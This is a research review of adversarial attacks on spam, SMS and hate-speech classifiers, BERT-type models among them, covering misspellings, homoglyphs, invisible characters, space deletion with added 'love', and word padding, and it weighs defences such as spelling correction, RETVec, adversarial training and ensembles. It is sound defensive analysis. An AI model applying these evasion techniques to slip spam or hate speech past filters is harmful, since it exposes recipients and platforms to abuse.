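| Head score | 73.2 | 72.8 | 56.3 | 85.1 |
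| Tail score | 69.9 | 69.9 | 25.8 | 78.7 |
| Combined score | 44.8 | 40.0 | 48.1 | 75.4 |

The "99% to about 40%" figure comes from the two-way LSTM with the combined score. The 68% and 48% are average falls in accuracy across eight datasets, most of them unrelated to spam. These falls are relative to the original accuracy, so they are equivalent to attack success rates. Each average uses the scoring function that worked best for that model. With the same functions, the relative fall on Enron was 73% for the Word-LSTM and 20% for the Char-CNN.

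The combined score for ranking words did far better than the tail score in one of the two versions and far worse in the other, so the results don't show that either is better in general. The model that reads characters was harder to fool on this data, but the attack was still serious, cutting its accuracy from 96% to 75%.

Misspelling random words lowered the Word-LSTM's accuracy by 30% on Enron. Both versions conclude that random misspellings have little effect, which holds for most of the eight datasets, where the median drop was 2.6%. In the two-dataset version, misspelling random words did more damage to the Enron filters than the white-box method did.

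The likely reason is that "unknown" is itself a clue in Enron mail. Gao and colleagues found that 70% of the unknown words were in spam, which is full of odd spellings and invented names. Each typo therefore removes the original word and adds a sign of spam. Suppose a simple linear filter gives "thousands" a weight of +2 and "unknown" a weight of +0.8. Misspelling "thousands" lowers a spam message's score by 1.2, but misspelling a neutral word raises it by 0.8. In a legitimate email, where most words are neutral or innocent, nearly every typo pushes the score towards spam.

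Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it easier to get ham classified as spam than spam classified as ham. In one of their successful examples, the attack misspelled 14 words in a trader's question about pricing for the East Texas gas system, which raised the email's spam score from 0.00 to 1.00. A spammer couldn't edit the trader's email and wouldn't benefit from having it classified as spam.

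The two-dataset version used 3,672 ham and 1,500 spam messages, the same counts as subset 1 of Enron-Spam, so 29% of the messages were spam. The attack's headline error rate was 60%. If the test messages had the same mix, misclassified spam could account for at most 29 percentage points of that, so more than half of the errors must have been legitimate emails marked as spam. The share of spam that would reach an inbox could be anywhere from very little to nearly all.

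The actual mix of ham and spam is uncertain, because the paper also lists 3,672 and 1,500 as the sizes of the training and test sets. If the first number is all the ham and the second all the spam, that split can't be right, because the filter would have had no spam to learn from.

On Enron mail, the filters gave 90% of the altered messages the wrong label with a probability above 0.9. A provider that rechecked only the messages labeled with low probability would therefore miss them.

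### Using the same misspellings on other models

Gao and colleagues tested whether misspelled messages prepared against one model also work against others. They used four LSTMs that differed in reading direction and in whether they started from word representations learned on other text. In the two-dataset version, messages prepared against one model cut the accuracy of the others to between 31% and 61%. In the eight-dataset version, accuracy fell from about 90% to between 20% and 50%.

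Neither range shows how well misspelled spam transfers between models. The two-dataset version reports exactly the same accuracies for spam as for film reviews when a model is attacked with messages prepared against that same model. All four models also shared the weakness of replacing unfamiliar strings with "unknown", so good transfer between them is little evidence of how the attack would affect a model that reads characters or word fragments.

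### Correcting the spelling first

An obvious defence is to run a spelling corrector before the classifier. Gao and colleagues tried this with a standard Python package on a four-class task, where the model's accuracy was 88.5% before the attack.

| Edit to each chosen word | Accuracy under attack | With spelling correction |
|---|---|---|
| Insert one letter | 12.3% | 82.1% |
| Swap two letters | 14.8% | 77.3% |
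| Replace one letter | 12.3% | 74.9% |
| Delete one letter | 14.1% | 62.4% |
| Replace two letters | 11.9% | 54.5% |
| Delete two letters | 14.3% | 33.7% |

Spelling correction undoes most of the damage from one-letter misspellings but much less of the damage from two-letter ones. The second wrong letter also makes the message harder to read, though the experiment doesn't measure how much harder. Correction was slow because the package handled messages one at a time. It also removes evidence of spam, because odd spellings are a sign of spam in Enron mail and a filter given only the corrected text can't use them.

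A general-purpose corrector may also guess the wrong word. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) built a neural network to correct misspellings and trained it on words with added, dropped, swapped and mistyped letters. It predicts the intended words in a sentence, and when it can't recognise one it follows a fallback rule, such as leaving the word unchanged or substituting a neutral one. They tested it on film reviews with BERT, a widely used language model that splits unfamiliar words into fragments. A single well-chosen character edit cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. The word recogniser raised it to 75%, which was better than an ordinary spelling corrector or adversarial training achieved but still 15 points below the original accuracy.

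*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google encoder that works without a dictionary. It converts the characters of each word into a compact code, which a small neural network turns into 256 numbers. The researchers trained that network to give a word and its misspellings similar numbers, so "thuosands" ends up close to "thousands" instead of being grouped with every other unknown string.

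Google reported in a November 2023 security blog post that switching Gmail's spam classifier to RETVec had improved spam detection by 38%, reduced false positives by 19.4% and cut the classifier's use of Google's AI chips by 83%. This defence therefore saved computing power, whereas a spelling corrector requires more. The post doesn't give the baseline for the improvements, so they can't be converted into numbers of messages, and nobody outside Google can repeat the test on Gmail's mail. The results are also for the spam Gmail was receiving at the time, and much of that hadn't been altered by an attack algorithm.

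### Training on misspelled messages

Gao and colleagues also tried adversarial training. They generated 20,000 altered messages, mixed them with the originals and trained the model for ten more passes through the data. Accuracy rose from about 12% to 62% on altered messages and fell slightly on ordinary ones. The 12% is well below anything in their Enron results but matches their results on the four-class task, so the experiment probably didn't involve spam. They don't describe running a new attack on the retrained model, as Ebrahimi and colleagues did with theirs. A new attack would probably have lowered the 62%.

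### Six neural filters in 2025

Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) repeated these attacks on a wider range of filters in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*. They trained six neural networks on each of three corpora: SpamAssassin, the whole of Enron-Spam, and a 2007 TREC spam corpus. Five learned from the spam data alone: an LSTM, an LSTM with an attention layer (which learns how much weight to give each word), a CNN, a plain "dense" network, and a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The sixth was DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT that had already learned from a large amount of general text.

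The attacks altered letters, whole words or sentences. To choose the words, Hotoğlu and colleagues compared the replace-one score with two alternatives. One used the attention layer's weights. For the other, which they call spam weights, they submitted each word to the LSTM filter by itself and recorded the spam score. An attacker can do this once per word and reuse the list on every message, much as Lowd and Meek's spammer could reuse a list of good words. Ranking the words this way took less than a minute, compared with hours for the replace-one score.

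Choosing words by spam weights also lowered accuracy far more than choosing them by the replace-one score. Inserting letters into the chosen words left the LSTM with 64.4% accuracy on Enron-Spam when using spam weights, compared with 96.1% when using the replace-one score. One possible reason is that a typical spam message contains several suspicious words, so replacing any one of them barely changes the score. Scoring the words separately avoids this problem.

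The next table gives accuracy on Enron-Spam, in per cent, when the attack used spam weights to select 3% of the corpus. The letter attacks altered 30% of the characters in each selected word.

| Filter | No attack | Letters swapped | Letters inserted | Words made unknown | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6 | 85.1 | 64.4 | 55.4 | 96.3 |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1 | 89.8 | 79.9 | 76.3 | 97.4 |
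| CNN | 98.9 | 88.4 | 77.1 | 88.8 | 97.1 |
| Dense network | 98.4 | 89.8 | 79.4 | 81.1 | 96.8 |
| Transformer | 97.2 | 90.1 | 85.4 | 85.6 | 96.6 |
| DistilBERT | 97.3 | 72.7 | 63.7 | 55.4 | 93.8 |

The LSTM did badly partly because the attack took its word list from that model. The other five models faced a transferred attack, so DistilBERT's results are more worrying than the LSTM's. DistilBERT breaks misspelled English words into fragments instead of treating them all as one "unknown" entry, but the fragments can be just as misleading. Synonyms did little harm, partly because many of the selected words had none.

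When the attack made the selected words unknown, the LSTM filter had an accuracy of 55%. It mislabelled 93% of one class and almost none of the other. Hotoğlu and colleagues explain this as spam marked as ham, but elsewhere they define the same column of errors as ham marked as spam. If their explanation is right, the filter had almost stopped blocking spam.

The letter attacks alter words much more than DeepWordBug does. In one of the paper's examples, deleting 30% of the letters in "localhost" leaves "lclhst", and inserting the same number gives "loscahblhost". The paper doesn't report whether people could still read the altered emails. A spam message can't contain a model's "unknown" marker, but a misspelling has the same effect on a model with a fixed dictionary.

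The sentence-level attack that best matches a spammer's goal inserts a legitimate sentence into a spam email. Five of the filters kept an accuracy above 91% under this attack, but the CNN fell to 59%. These numbers may be unreliable because the results contain duplicated rows. The LSTM with attention has identical error counts for two different attacks, and one of DistilBERT's rows matches one of the dense network's.

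The last test used 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails written by GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI. DistilBERT labelled 71% of them correctly, while the other five filters scored between 32% and 46%, worse than chance. Hotoğlu and colleagues count this as an attack, although nobody had adapted the emails to the filters. Each of the five weaker filters gave at least three quarters of the emails the same label. This is consistent with the filters having learned to recognise Enron's mail, which would not help them identify legitimate messages from elsewhere.

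### Filters on people's phones

Very few experiments test filters that people use. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested three spam-filtering apps for text messages in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*. Text messages are shorter than emails, but spammers use the same tricks in both. The researchers sent messages to phones running the apps from a newly registered SIM card, so that no filter could block it based on its reputation. Their attacks changed at most one character per word, and only in the 500 most frequent spam keywords. They kept links and phone numbers unchanged so that the scam would still work.

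They also tried changes that readers can't see. One inserts invisible characters into a word, and another replaces letters with homoglyphs, lookalike characters from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". Both survived delivery to an Android phone and an iPhone. A third, which uses control characters to reverse the order of the text on screen, did not survive, although earlier laboratory studies had included it.

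| App | Spam caught, unaltered | Space inserted | Letter deleted | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6% | 47.3% | 59.4% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 51.4% | 60.4% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 54.8% | 58.3% | 46.3% | 40.4% |

All the attacked messages were spam, so these percentages are the share of spam each app caught. Inserting a single space in a keyword got about half of the spam past every app. Salman and colleagues told the developers about this six months before publication and received no reply.

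A BERT model they trained on recent messages did much better. It caught 99.0% of unaltered spam and at least 94% after any of the visible changes or the invisible characters, but only 41.3% after homoglyphs. DistilBERT's poor results in the 2025 study therefore don't mean that models of this type always fail on typos. That study used far heavier edits and different training data.

Adversarial training on examples of every attack raised the BERT model's detection of homoglyph spam to 99.5%. It also raised the share of legitimate messages the model blocked from 0.30% to 0.82%. The paper is inconsistent about whether the training examples came from the test set or the training set. If they came from the test set, the results are too favourable.

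A provider can't train on attacks it hasn't seen, so Salman and colleagues also trained a version of the model on only two attacks, inserted letters and invisible characters. This version came within 2.3 points of the fully trained model on other visible edits. It did much worse on homoglyphs, which are lookalike characters from another alphabet, catching 79.7%, almost 20 points less than the fully trained model.

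To close this gap, they combined the partly trained BERT model with an LSTM and fastText, a simple and fast classifier, and blocked a message if any of the three flagged it. They call this the minority rule. An altered message then has to get past every detector, which is harder if the detectors process text differently. The combination caught 88.6% of homoglyph spam. Requiring two of the three to flag a message reduced this to 48.6%, and requiring all three reduced it to 20.6%.

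The drawback is that any one detector can block a legitimate message by mistake. The trio blocked 2.94% of legitimate messages. A group of seven detectors, without the partly trained model, blocked 11.36% and still caught only 85.0% of homoglyph spam. If 1,000 of 10,000 incoming messages were spam, the single BERT model trained on every attack would block about 74 legitimate messages, the trio about 265 and the group of seven more than 1,000. With the group of seven, half of the messages in the spam folder would be legitimate.

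The single model also caught more homoglyph spam than either group, because it had trained on homoglyphs. The trio therefore does better only against attacks that the provider hasn't anticipated. For bank alerts and one-time passwords, where a blocked message can lock someone out of an account, Salman and colleagues recommend blocking a message only when a majority or all of the detectors flag it. Most homoglyph spam gets through under those rules.

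## Email spam and Twitter spam when the links must keep working

Readers can still recognise "thousands" when it is misspelled as "thuosands", but changing one letter of a web address sends anyone who clicks it to an error page or somebody else's site. Spam usually makes money only when readers visit a site, write to an address or call a number, so a message with a broken link is worthless to its sender even if it reaches inboxes. In the game that Dalvi and colleagues described, the spammer would bear the cost of disguising the message and get no reward.

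In *ReinforceBug*, Sabir, Babar and Gaire (2021) designed an attack that had to keep links working and ran it on Enron email and Twitter spam. They compared it with two earlier attacks, TextBugger and TextFooler, which could alter links.

### TextBugger and TextFooler

Both earlier attacks are score-based and, like DeepWordBug, start with the words that matter most. They find these words by deleting one word at a time.

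*TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) tries five edits on each important word. Two are DeepWordBug's deletions and swaps. The others insert a space, replace a letter with a lookalike or a neighbour on the keyboard, or replace the whole word with one of similar meaning. TextBugger keeps the edit that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word. It stops if the altered text's similarity to the original falls to 0.8 or below, on a scale where 1 means identical. A separate model measures this similarity by converting both texts to lists of numbers and comparing them. On film reviews, TextBugger made ten sentiment classifiers, most of them commercial services, give the wrong label in 66% to 100% of cases while changing at most 9% of the words.

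TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), only replaces words with synonyms, and it checks grammar and overall meaning. If no synonym of the most important word changes the classifier's answer, TextFooler keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence in that answer and moves to the next word.

### How ReinforceBug learns what to change

TextBugger and TextFooler start from scratch with every message, whereas ReinforceBug learns from a collection of messages which edits tend to work, then applies those edits to new messages. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns a rule, called a policy, for choosing the actions that earn more.

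The policy's input, or state, is a list of frequent words that influence the classifier. To measure a word's influence, Sabir and colleagues delete it from each message that contains it and average the relative change in the score:

importance(w) = average of |F(E) − F(E without w)| / F(E),

where F(E) is the classifier's confidence in the correct label for message E.

Each action combines a word from this list, one of 14 types of edit, and one possible result of that edit. The edits include introducing typos, substituting lookalike characters or synonyms, adding a related word, exchanging "$" and "dollar", writing numbers as words, and abbreviating weekdays and months. The program makes the same change in every message that contains the word, except those the classifier already misclassifies. It can change each word only once per training run.

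Before training, the program marks the parts of each message that it must not change. In Enron email, these are links, email addresses, IP addresses, and the names of people and organisations. In tweets, they are only links and mentions of other users. Neither list includes phone numbers.

The program then discards any altered message that has too many spelling or grammar errors, or whose similarity to the original is 0.60 or less, and submits the rest to the classifier. The reward is the relative fall in the classifier's confidence score, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.72 gives a reward of 0.20. Once the score drops below a set threshold, the message counts as a success, and the reward then also rises with similarity to the original and falls with the number of errors and altered words. Because the rewards depend on confidence scores, the method as described wouldn't work on a filter that reveals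 only its decisions.

### Results on email and tweets

The emails average 244 words, with 3.07% misspelled, while the tweets average 15 words, with 10.67% misspelled. The tweets come from the UtkML competition. The source of the emails is less clear because the paper cites only a wiki's list of spam datasets. The email training and test sets total about 38,500 messages, more than the 33,716 in Enron-Spam, so they either overlap or come from a different collection.

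Each attack targeted a recurrent convolutional network, which combines features of an LSTM and a CNN. The network's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 98.3% on email and 94.2% on tweets. Sabir and colleagues trained ReinforceBug on 70% of the messages they had used to test the classifiers, and the table gives the results on that same 70%.

| Data and attack | Success rate | Words changed | Links changed | Similarity to original |
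|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, TextBugger | 43.09% | 46.64% | 35.21% | 61.51% |
| Email, TextFooler | 22.31% | 10.60% | 9.09% | 76.62% |
| Email, ReinforceBug | 33.21% | 11.09% | 0% | 85.66% |
| Tweets, TextBugger | 65.98% | 24.74% | 97.67% | 58.80% |
| Tweets, TextFooler | 12.66% | 11.89% | 99.10% | 73.79% |
| Tweets, ReinforceBug | 14.99% | 11.29% | 0% | 80.86% |

The paper's text says that TextBugger altered 9.09% of the email links, but its table gives that figure for TextFooler and 35.21% for TextBugger.

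On tweets, the two older attacks, TextBugger and TextFooler, broke almost every link. If every tweet they disguised successfully had contained one link, and they broke those links at the same rate as links in other tweets, TextBugger's success rate with working links would be about 1.5% instead of 65.98%, and TextFooler's about 0.1%. The real reduction is probably smaller because some tweets have no link, but the paper doesn't report how many. Links in email survived more often, perhaps because a 244-word message has many other words to change.

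The comparison isn't quite fair to TextBugger. Sabir and colleagues gave the link rule only to ReinforceBug, so the experiment can't separate how much protecting links hinders an attack from how much a learned policy helps it. They also seem to have let TextBugger change the meaning of the text more than Li and colleagues did, since its average similarity was about 0.6 and the original attack requires at least 0.8. That may be why TextBugger changed nearly half the words in an email.

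ReinforceBug succeeded on 31.80% of emails and 12.68% of tweets in the remaining 30% of messages, which it hadn't learned from. The policy therefore carried over to new messages with little loss. ReinforceBug took 32 hours on the emails, compared with 43 for TextBugger and 51 for TextFooler. The paper doesn't report the number of queries, which would matter more to a spammer than running time.

TextFooler succeeded on 12.59% of these new tweets, so ReinforceBug fooled the classifier on only about one more tweet. ReinforceBug's main advantage here is that the links in its altered tweets still work. Sabir and colleagues argue that TextFooler does badly on tweets because misspelled and informal words have no synonyms. But ReinforceBug can also use typos and added words, and it did hardly better. A 15-word tweet may contain few of the words that its policy has learned to change.

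### Harmless tweets turned into spam

ReinforceBug's attack is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. One of the paper's examples is a harmless tweet about wishing to have spent a day off with family. The classifier labeled the original harmless with 100% confidence and the altered version spam with 98% confidence. Like the trader's email that DeepWordBug got labeled as spam, this tweet is of no use to a spammer, so keeping its links working serves no purpose. The paper doesn't separate its success rates by class, so the share of spam that got through with working links is unknown.

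*Every Character Counts* (2025) avoids this problem by altering only phishing emails and counting only those that the classifier then labels as clean. Its data includes 13,976 "phishing" emails from an Enron set, but these are probably ordinary spam from Enron-Spam.

The classifiers are also dated. Sabir and colleagues tested four networks with pre-transformer architectures, although BERT had been available since 2018. The words that most affected the Twitter classifier included "news", "trump", "obama" and "police". This suggests that it had partly learned which topics the accounts labelled as spam were discussing when the tweets were collected, and those topics would soon change.

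### Link rules in newer attacks

Protecting links takes little extra work. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), a study of spam in text messages, modified TextAttack, a software library of published attacks, to leave links, email addresses and phone numbers unchanged. Salman and colleagues followed the same rule when they tested phone apps. Sabir and colleagues could have compared all three attacks under the same conditions by making a similar change.

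Other recent work instead limits how much the text can change. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) uses limits such as a maximum edit distance and a ban on changing very common words. Neither limit protects links, because changing a single letter is enough to break a link but adds very little to the edit distance.

Real spammers, however, have more freedom than an attack that must leave links unchanged. They can't misspell a link without breaking it, but they can replace it with another that works. *Robust ML-based Detection* lists several ways to do this, including registering a domain that resembles a well-known one and using a deceptive subdomain. An attack that keeps the original link gives the filter a clue that a spammer could have removed. ReinforceBug's success rates may therefore underestimate what a spammer with a supply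 of new domains could achieve.

Adding words is a simpler way to keep a message working, since nothing in the original has to change. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes the "magic word" attack, a newer version of the good-word attack. The attacker first calculates a change to the email's numerical representation that would fool a classifier, then finds words that produce that change when added to the email. The paper reports that the attack worked against traditional classifiers even when the attacker knew little or nothing about the filter.

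One defence against added words, mentioned in Hotoğlu and colleagues' review of earlier work, is to divide an email into segments before classifying it. Harmless words at the end of an email are then less likely to offset the score of the sales pitch at the top. Segmenting would do little against ReinforceBug, which spreads its edits through the message.

### Sending the same messages to other filters

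To measure transfer, Sabir and colleagues took the messages that had fooled their main classifier and submitted them to three others trained on the same data. The table gives the percentage that fooled each one.

| Second classifier | Email: TextBugger | Email: TextFooler | Email: ReinforceBug | Tweets: TextBugger | Tweets: TextFooler | Tweets: ReinforceBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-level CNN | 51.0 | 47.0 | 47.3 | 11.7 | 24.0 | 53.5 |
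| Word-level CNN | 17.3 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 30.8 | 41.6 | 42.6 |
| Two-way LSTM | 16.5 | 12.3 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 49.7 | 52.0 |

These percentages count only the messages that fooled the first classifier. ReinforceBug fooled the first email classifier 33.21% of the time, and 16.3% of those messages also fooled the two-way LSTM, so about 5% of all the attacked emails fooled both. About 16% fooled both the first classifier and the character-level CNN. On tweets, the corresponding share is between 6% and 8% for all three classifiers.

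Even these figures may be too high, because the messages that are easiest to disguise are often borderline cases, and a second classifier may have mislabelled some of them before the attack. The paper doesn't report how the other classifiers labelled the unaltered messages.

The two-way LSTM resisted most of the transferred emails, although its ordinary accuracy was slightly lower than the main classifier's (97.6% versus 98.3%). A provider choosing between them on accuracy alone would miss this difference in resistance.

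### Does the length of the word vectors matter?

Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, propose a way to keep attacks from transferring between classifiers. They focus on the embedding dimension, the length of the list of numbers that represents each word. They trained ten LSTM classifiers with dimensions from 100 to 1,100, attacked each with a method based on TextFooler, and tested the altered texts on all ten.

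Their Twitter dataset is Sentiment140, which labels tweets as positive or negative. The results therefore concern sentiment, not spam.

Before the attack, the classifiers were 79% to 82% accurate on tweets. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 67% on tweets altered to fool the classifier being tested, but only to between 65% and 75% on tweets altered to fool one of the others. The gap was much wider on film reviews, where accuracy was 22% to 33% on reviews altered to fool the classifier being tested and 68% to 86% on reviews altered to fool another. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that an attack works well only on a classifier with the same embedding dimension.

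The experiment doesn't establish that the dimension is responsible. The only classifier with a matching dimension was the one queried during the attack, so the results could be ordinary weak transfer between separately trained models. Testing the explanation would require a second classifier with the same dimension, trained from a different random start. If the attack failed on that one too, the dimension would not explain the failures.

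Attacks also transferred between the Twitter classifiers. Tweets altered to fool the 100-dimension classifier lowered its accuracy by 22 percentage points and the accuracy of the others by 7 to 10 points.

As a defence, Chattopadhyay and colleagues combined three or five classifiers with different dimensions and let them vote. The groups were 68% to 74% accurate on the altered tweets, compared with 81% on unaltered ones. This is better than a single classifier facing an attack designed for it, but no better than one facing an attack designed for a different classifier. The attack never queried the group, whereas a spammer facing such a filter would see the whole group's scores or decisions and could adapt messages to them.

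### Changing the account instead of the message

On Twitter a spammer can change the account that posts a message and keep the same text and link. Imam (2021), in *Adversary-Aware, Machine Learning-based Detection of Spam in Twitter Hashtags*, studied campaigns that advertised dubious health products under popular Arabic hashtags. Many of their tweets came from hijacked accounts that were years old and had posted very little. Spam detectors tend to flag new accounts that post a lot, so these accounts looked safe. Detectors based on sudden changes in an account's behaviour also failed, because the accounts had too little history for comparison.

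Imam responded by giving the classifier an account's average number of posts per day since its creation. Spammers can't change an account's creation date as they can the text of a tweet. With this feature, a classifier trained without hijacked accounts caught 70% of the spam in a test set that included them, compared with 59% without the feature. When the training data included hijacked accounts, accuracy was 97% with or without the feature. The 97% figure is doubtful because the training set has the same counts as Imam's whole collection, so it probably contained the test tweets.

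The complete detector uses four classifiers, one each for the account's statistics, the tweet's text, the account's description and the emojis. If the statistics and text classifiers agree, the detector uses their answer. If they disagree, it uses the description classifier's answer, under Imam's rules. The emoji classifier doesn't change the outcome in any of the 16 possible combinations of answers, although its disagreement can help flag a tweet for a human analyst.

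The analyst keeps the detector up to date as spammers change their methods. Imam simulated this by feeding the account classifier successive batches of 350 tweets with a rising share from hijacked accounts. The system raised an alarm when accuracy fell below the level expected from training, which happened when hijacked accounts made up 14% of a batch. A spammer who stayed at 10% would have gone unnoticed. Retraining on the batch that triggered the alarm improved detection, and the improvement was steadier when Imam added artificial examples similar to the new spam.

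In the simulation the correct labels were already known, but no one can measure a working detector's accuracy on new tweets until someone labels them. Imam therefore proposes calling in the analyst when the four classifiers disagree on more than 10% of a batch. That warning would fail if a new disguise made all four classifiers err in the same way.

The campaigns also put their advertisements inside images, where a text classifier can't read them. Readers can still dial a phone number shown in an image. Imam trained a program to extract the text from such images. It did better than two existing programs, but recognised only 57% of the English text and 46% of the Arabic.

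## Hate speech on Twitter disguised by spacing and added words

People posting hate speech can use cruder disguises than spammers, because their posts usually contain no link that has to keep working and the target only has to understand the message. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, got nearly all hate speech past every word-based classifier they tested by deleting the spaces between words and adding the word "love".

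### Seven classifiers and four sets of posts

Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt seven classifiers from four earlier papers. Two of them count runs of up to five characters and feed the counts to either a linear model (logistic regression) or a small neural network (a perceptron). Both were trained on about 116,000 comments by Wikipedia editors, 12% of which were personal attacks.

The other five use whole words and were trained on tweets. One is Davidson and colleagues' classifier, which labels tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Another is an LSTM trained on Waseem and Hovy's racist and sexist tweets. The remaining three are versions of a network that combines a CNN with a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM. One was trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, one on 2,435 tweets collected to study hatred of refugees and Muslims, and one on Davidson and colleagues' tweets, with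 offensive language counted as not hateful.

The researchers first retrained the four two-class designs on each set and tested them on other posts from the same set. They measured performance by macro-averaged F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and ordinary posts. Within each set, the designs did about equally well, scoring 0.85 to 0.87 on Wikipedia, 0.78 to 0.83 on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, 0.79 to 0.85 on the refugee tweets and 0.63 to 0.70 on Davidson and colleagues' tweets.

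They then tested each classifier on sets it had not learned from.

| Classifier and training set | Wikipedia | Davidson | Waseem and Hovy | Refugees and Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character logistic regression, Wikipedia | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Character perceptron, Wikipedia | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| CNN-GRU, Davidson | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| CNN-GRU, Waseem and Hovy | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
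| CNN-GRU, refugees and Muslims | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, Waseem and Hovy | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

No classifier scored above 0.51 on a data set it wasn't trained on. Labelling every Wikipedia comment as ordinary would score about 0.47, so the CNN-GRU networks' scores of 0.11 to 0.14 mean that they failed mainly by labelling most ordinary comments as attacks.

Four of the two-class models also labelled 60% to 77% of Davidson and colleagues' offensive but not hateful tweets as hate. The CNN-GRU trained on the refugee tweets mislabelled only 11% of them, but this was because over 40% of their words were missing from its small vocabulary, and it had learned to associate unknown words with ordinary speech. A disguise that makes hateful words unrecognisable to this model therefore both hides them and makes the tweet look more like ordinary speech. The Enron filters that Gao and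 colleagues attacked had learned to associate unknown words with spam instead.

### Typos, spaces and padding

Gröndahl and colleagues tried two versions of each of three kinds of change:

- To change words, they either swapped two letters inside a word, leaving the first and last in place, or used leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits.
- To change word boundaries, they either inserted a space at a random point in each content word or deleted every space in the post.
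- To pad the post, they added 10 to 50 random words at the end, taken either from a list of common English words or from the non-hateful part of the training data. This is the good-word attack applied to hate speech.

They altered only hateful posts, so unlike DeepWordBug's results on Enron mail, theirs don't include harmless messages turned into harmful ones.

An invented example shows why deleting spaces does so much damage. Suppose a word-based model flags any post that scores above 2, and gives "silly" a weight of +2, "geese" +1, other known words 0 and unknown words −0.5. The post "plumbers are silly geese" scores +3, so the model flags it. Without spaces, "plumbersaresillygeese" is one unknown word and scores −0.5, the same as a compliment written without spaces.

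A character-based model still finds "sil", "illy" and "silly" inside the long string. It loses only the character sequences that include a space, such as the one that shows where "silly" begins. It also picks up a few meaningless sequences where words are joined, such as "resil". If the sequences within words contribute +2.2 to the score and those with spaces contribute +0.8, removing the spaces lowers the score from +3 to +2.2, and the model still flags the post.

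The next table gives the F1 score for the hateful class under each attack. The number in brackets is the score after adversarial training, for which the researchers added an altered copy of every training post. The padding in the last column comes from non-hateful training posts.

| Classifier and training set | No attack | Typos | Leetspeak | Spaces added | Spaces deleted | Words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
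| Character logistic regression, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.60 (0.71) | 0.61 (0.74) | 0.75 (0.71) | 0.54 (0.75) | 0.47 (0.67) |
| Character perceptron, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.55 (0.71) | 0.59 (0.73) | 0.75 (0.71) | 0.56 (0.76) | 0.48 (0.67) |
| CNN-GRU, Davidson | 0.43 | 0.31 (0.35) | 0.00 (0.33) | 0.04 (0.34) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.01 (0.27) |
| CNN-GRU, Waseem and Hovy | 0.76 | 0.27 (0.67) | 0.09 (0.77) | 0.43 (0.66) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.50 (0.74) |
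| CNN-GRU, refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.23 (0.61) | 0.03 (0.76) | 0.08 (0.63) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.14 (0.64) |
| LSTM, Waseem and Hovy | 0.70 | 0.40 (0.66) | 0.19 (0.71) | 0.42 (0.64) | 0.00 (0.02) | 0.15 (0.69) |
| Word logistic regression, Davidson | 0.50 | 0.30 (0.42) | 0.04 (0.48) | 0.18 (0.44) | 0.01 (0.02) | 0.45 (0.30) |

Adversarial training restored much of the classifiers' lost performance, except for word-based models on posts with the spaces deleted. Each run-together post is a new string, so training on one doesn't help a word-based model classify the next. The character-based models recovered completely from this attack. Deleting all spaces from both the training posts and the incoming ones was a simpler remedy for these models, and gave scores of 0.72 to 0.74 however the attacker had changed the spacing.

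Padding posts with extra words was the most effective attack on the character-based models. The attacker didn't need to know the training data, since common English words lowered the models' scores to about 0.49, nearly as far as words from non-hateful posts did. Davidson and colleagues' classifier resisted padding because most of its non-hateful training examples are offensive tweets, and everyday words don't make a post look like one.

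The character-based models did better in these tests, but only they were trained on Wikipedia comments, which average 84 words, compared with 20 for the tweets. Adding 10 to 50 words dilutes a tweet much more than a long comment, so text length may explain some of the difference. Gröndahl and colleagues didn't attack a character-based model trained on tweets, which would have separated the effect of text length from that of model type. They also retrained the models on the same kinds of change that they tested, and didn't have human readers check whether the altered posts were still easy to understand.

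### What the word "love" adds

Deleting all spaces turns a post into a single unknown word for a word-based model, and the attack fails if the model associates unknown words with hate. Gröndahl and colleagues therefore added "love" as a separate word, as a sign of friendliness. Together, the two changes lowered the hateful-class score of all five word-based models to 0.01 or less, while the character-based models' scores fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55.

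Deleting the spaces alone caused nearly all of this damage. Adding "love" is better seen as a precaution for an attacker who doesn't know how the target model treats unknown words.

The researchers also tried the combined attack on Google's Perspective, a service that scores comments for "toxicity" from 0 to 1. Perspective described anything below 0.40 as unlikely to be toxic. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues had lowered the scores of nine sentences to 0.02–0.20 by adding typos, spaces and punctuation by hand. A year later the same altered sentences scored 0.38–0.94, so Google had evidently improved the service. Deleting spaces and adding "love" still lowered the nine scores from 0.88–0.99 to 0.15–0.37.

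Nine sentences are a small test, and most are political insults, such as calling Trump voters morons, rather than hate speech. Perspective has also changed again. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) cites a 2022 paper on a new generation of Perspective that uses character-level transformers, which fits Gröndahl and colleagues' advice to prefer character-based models.

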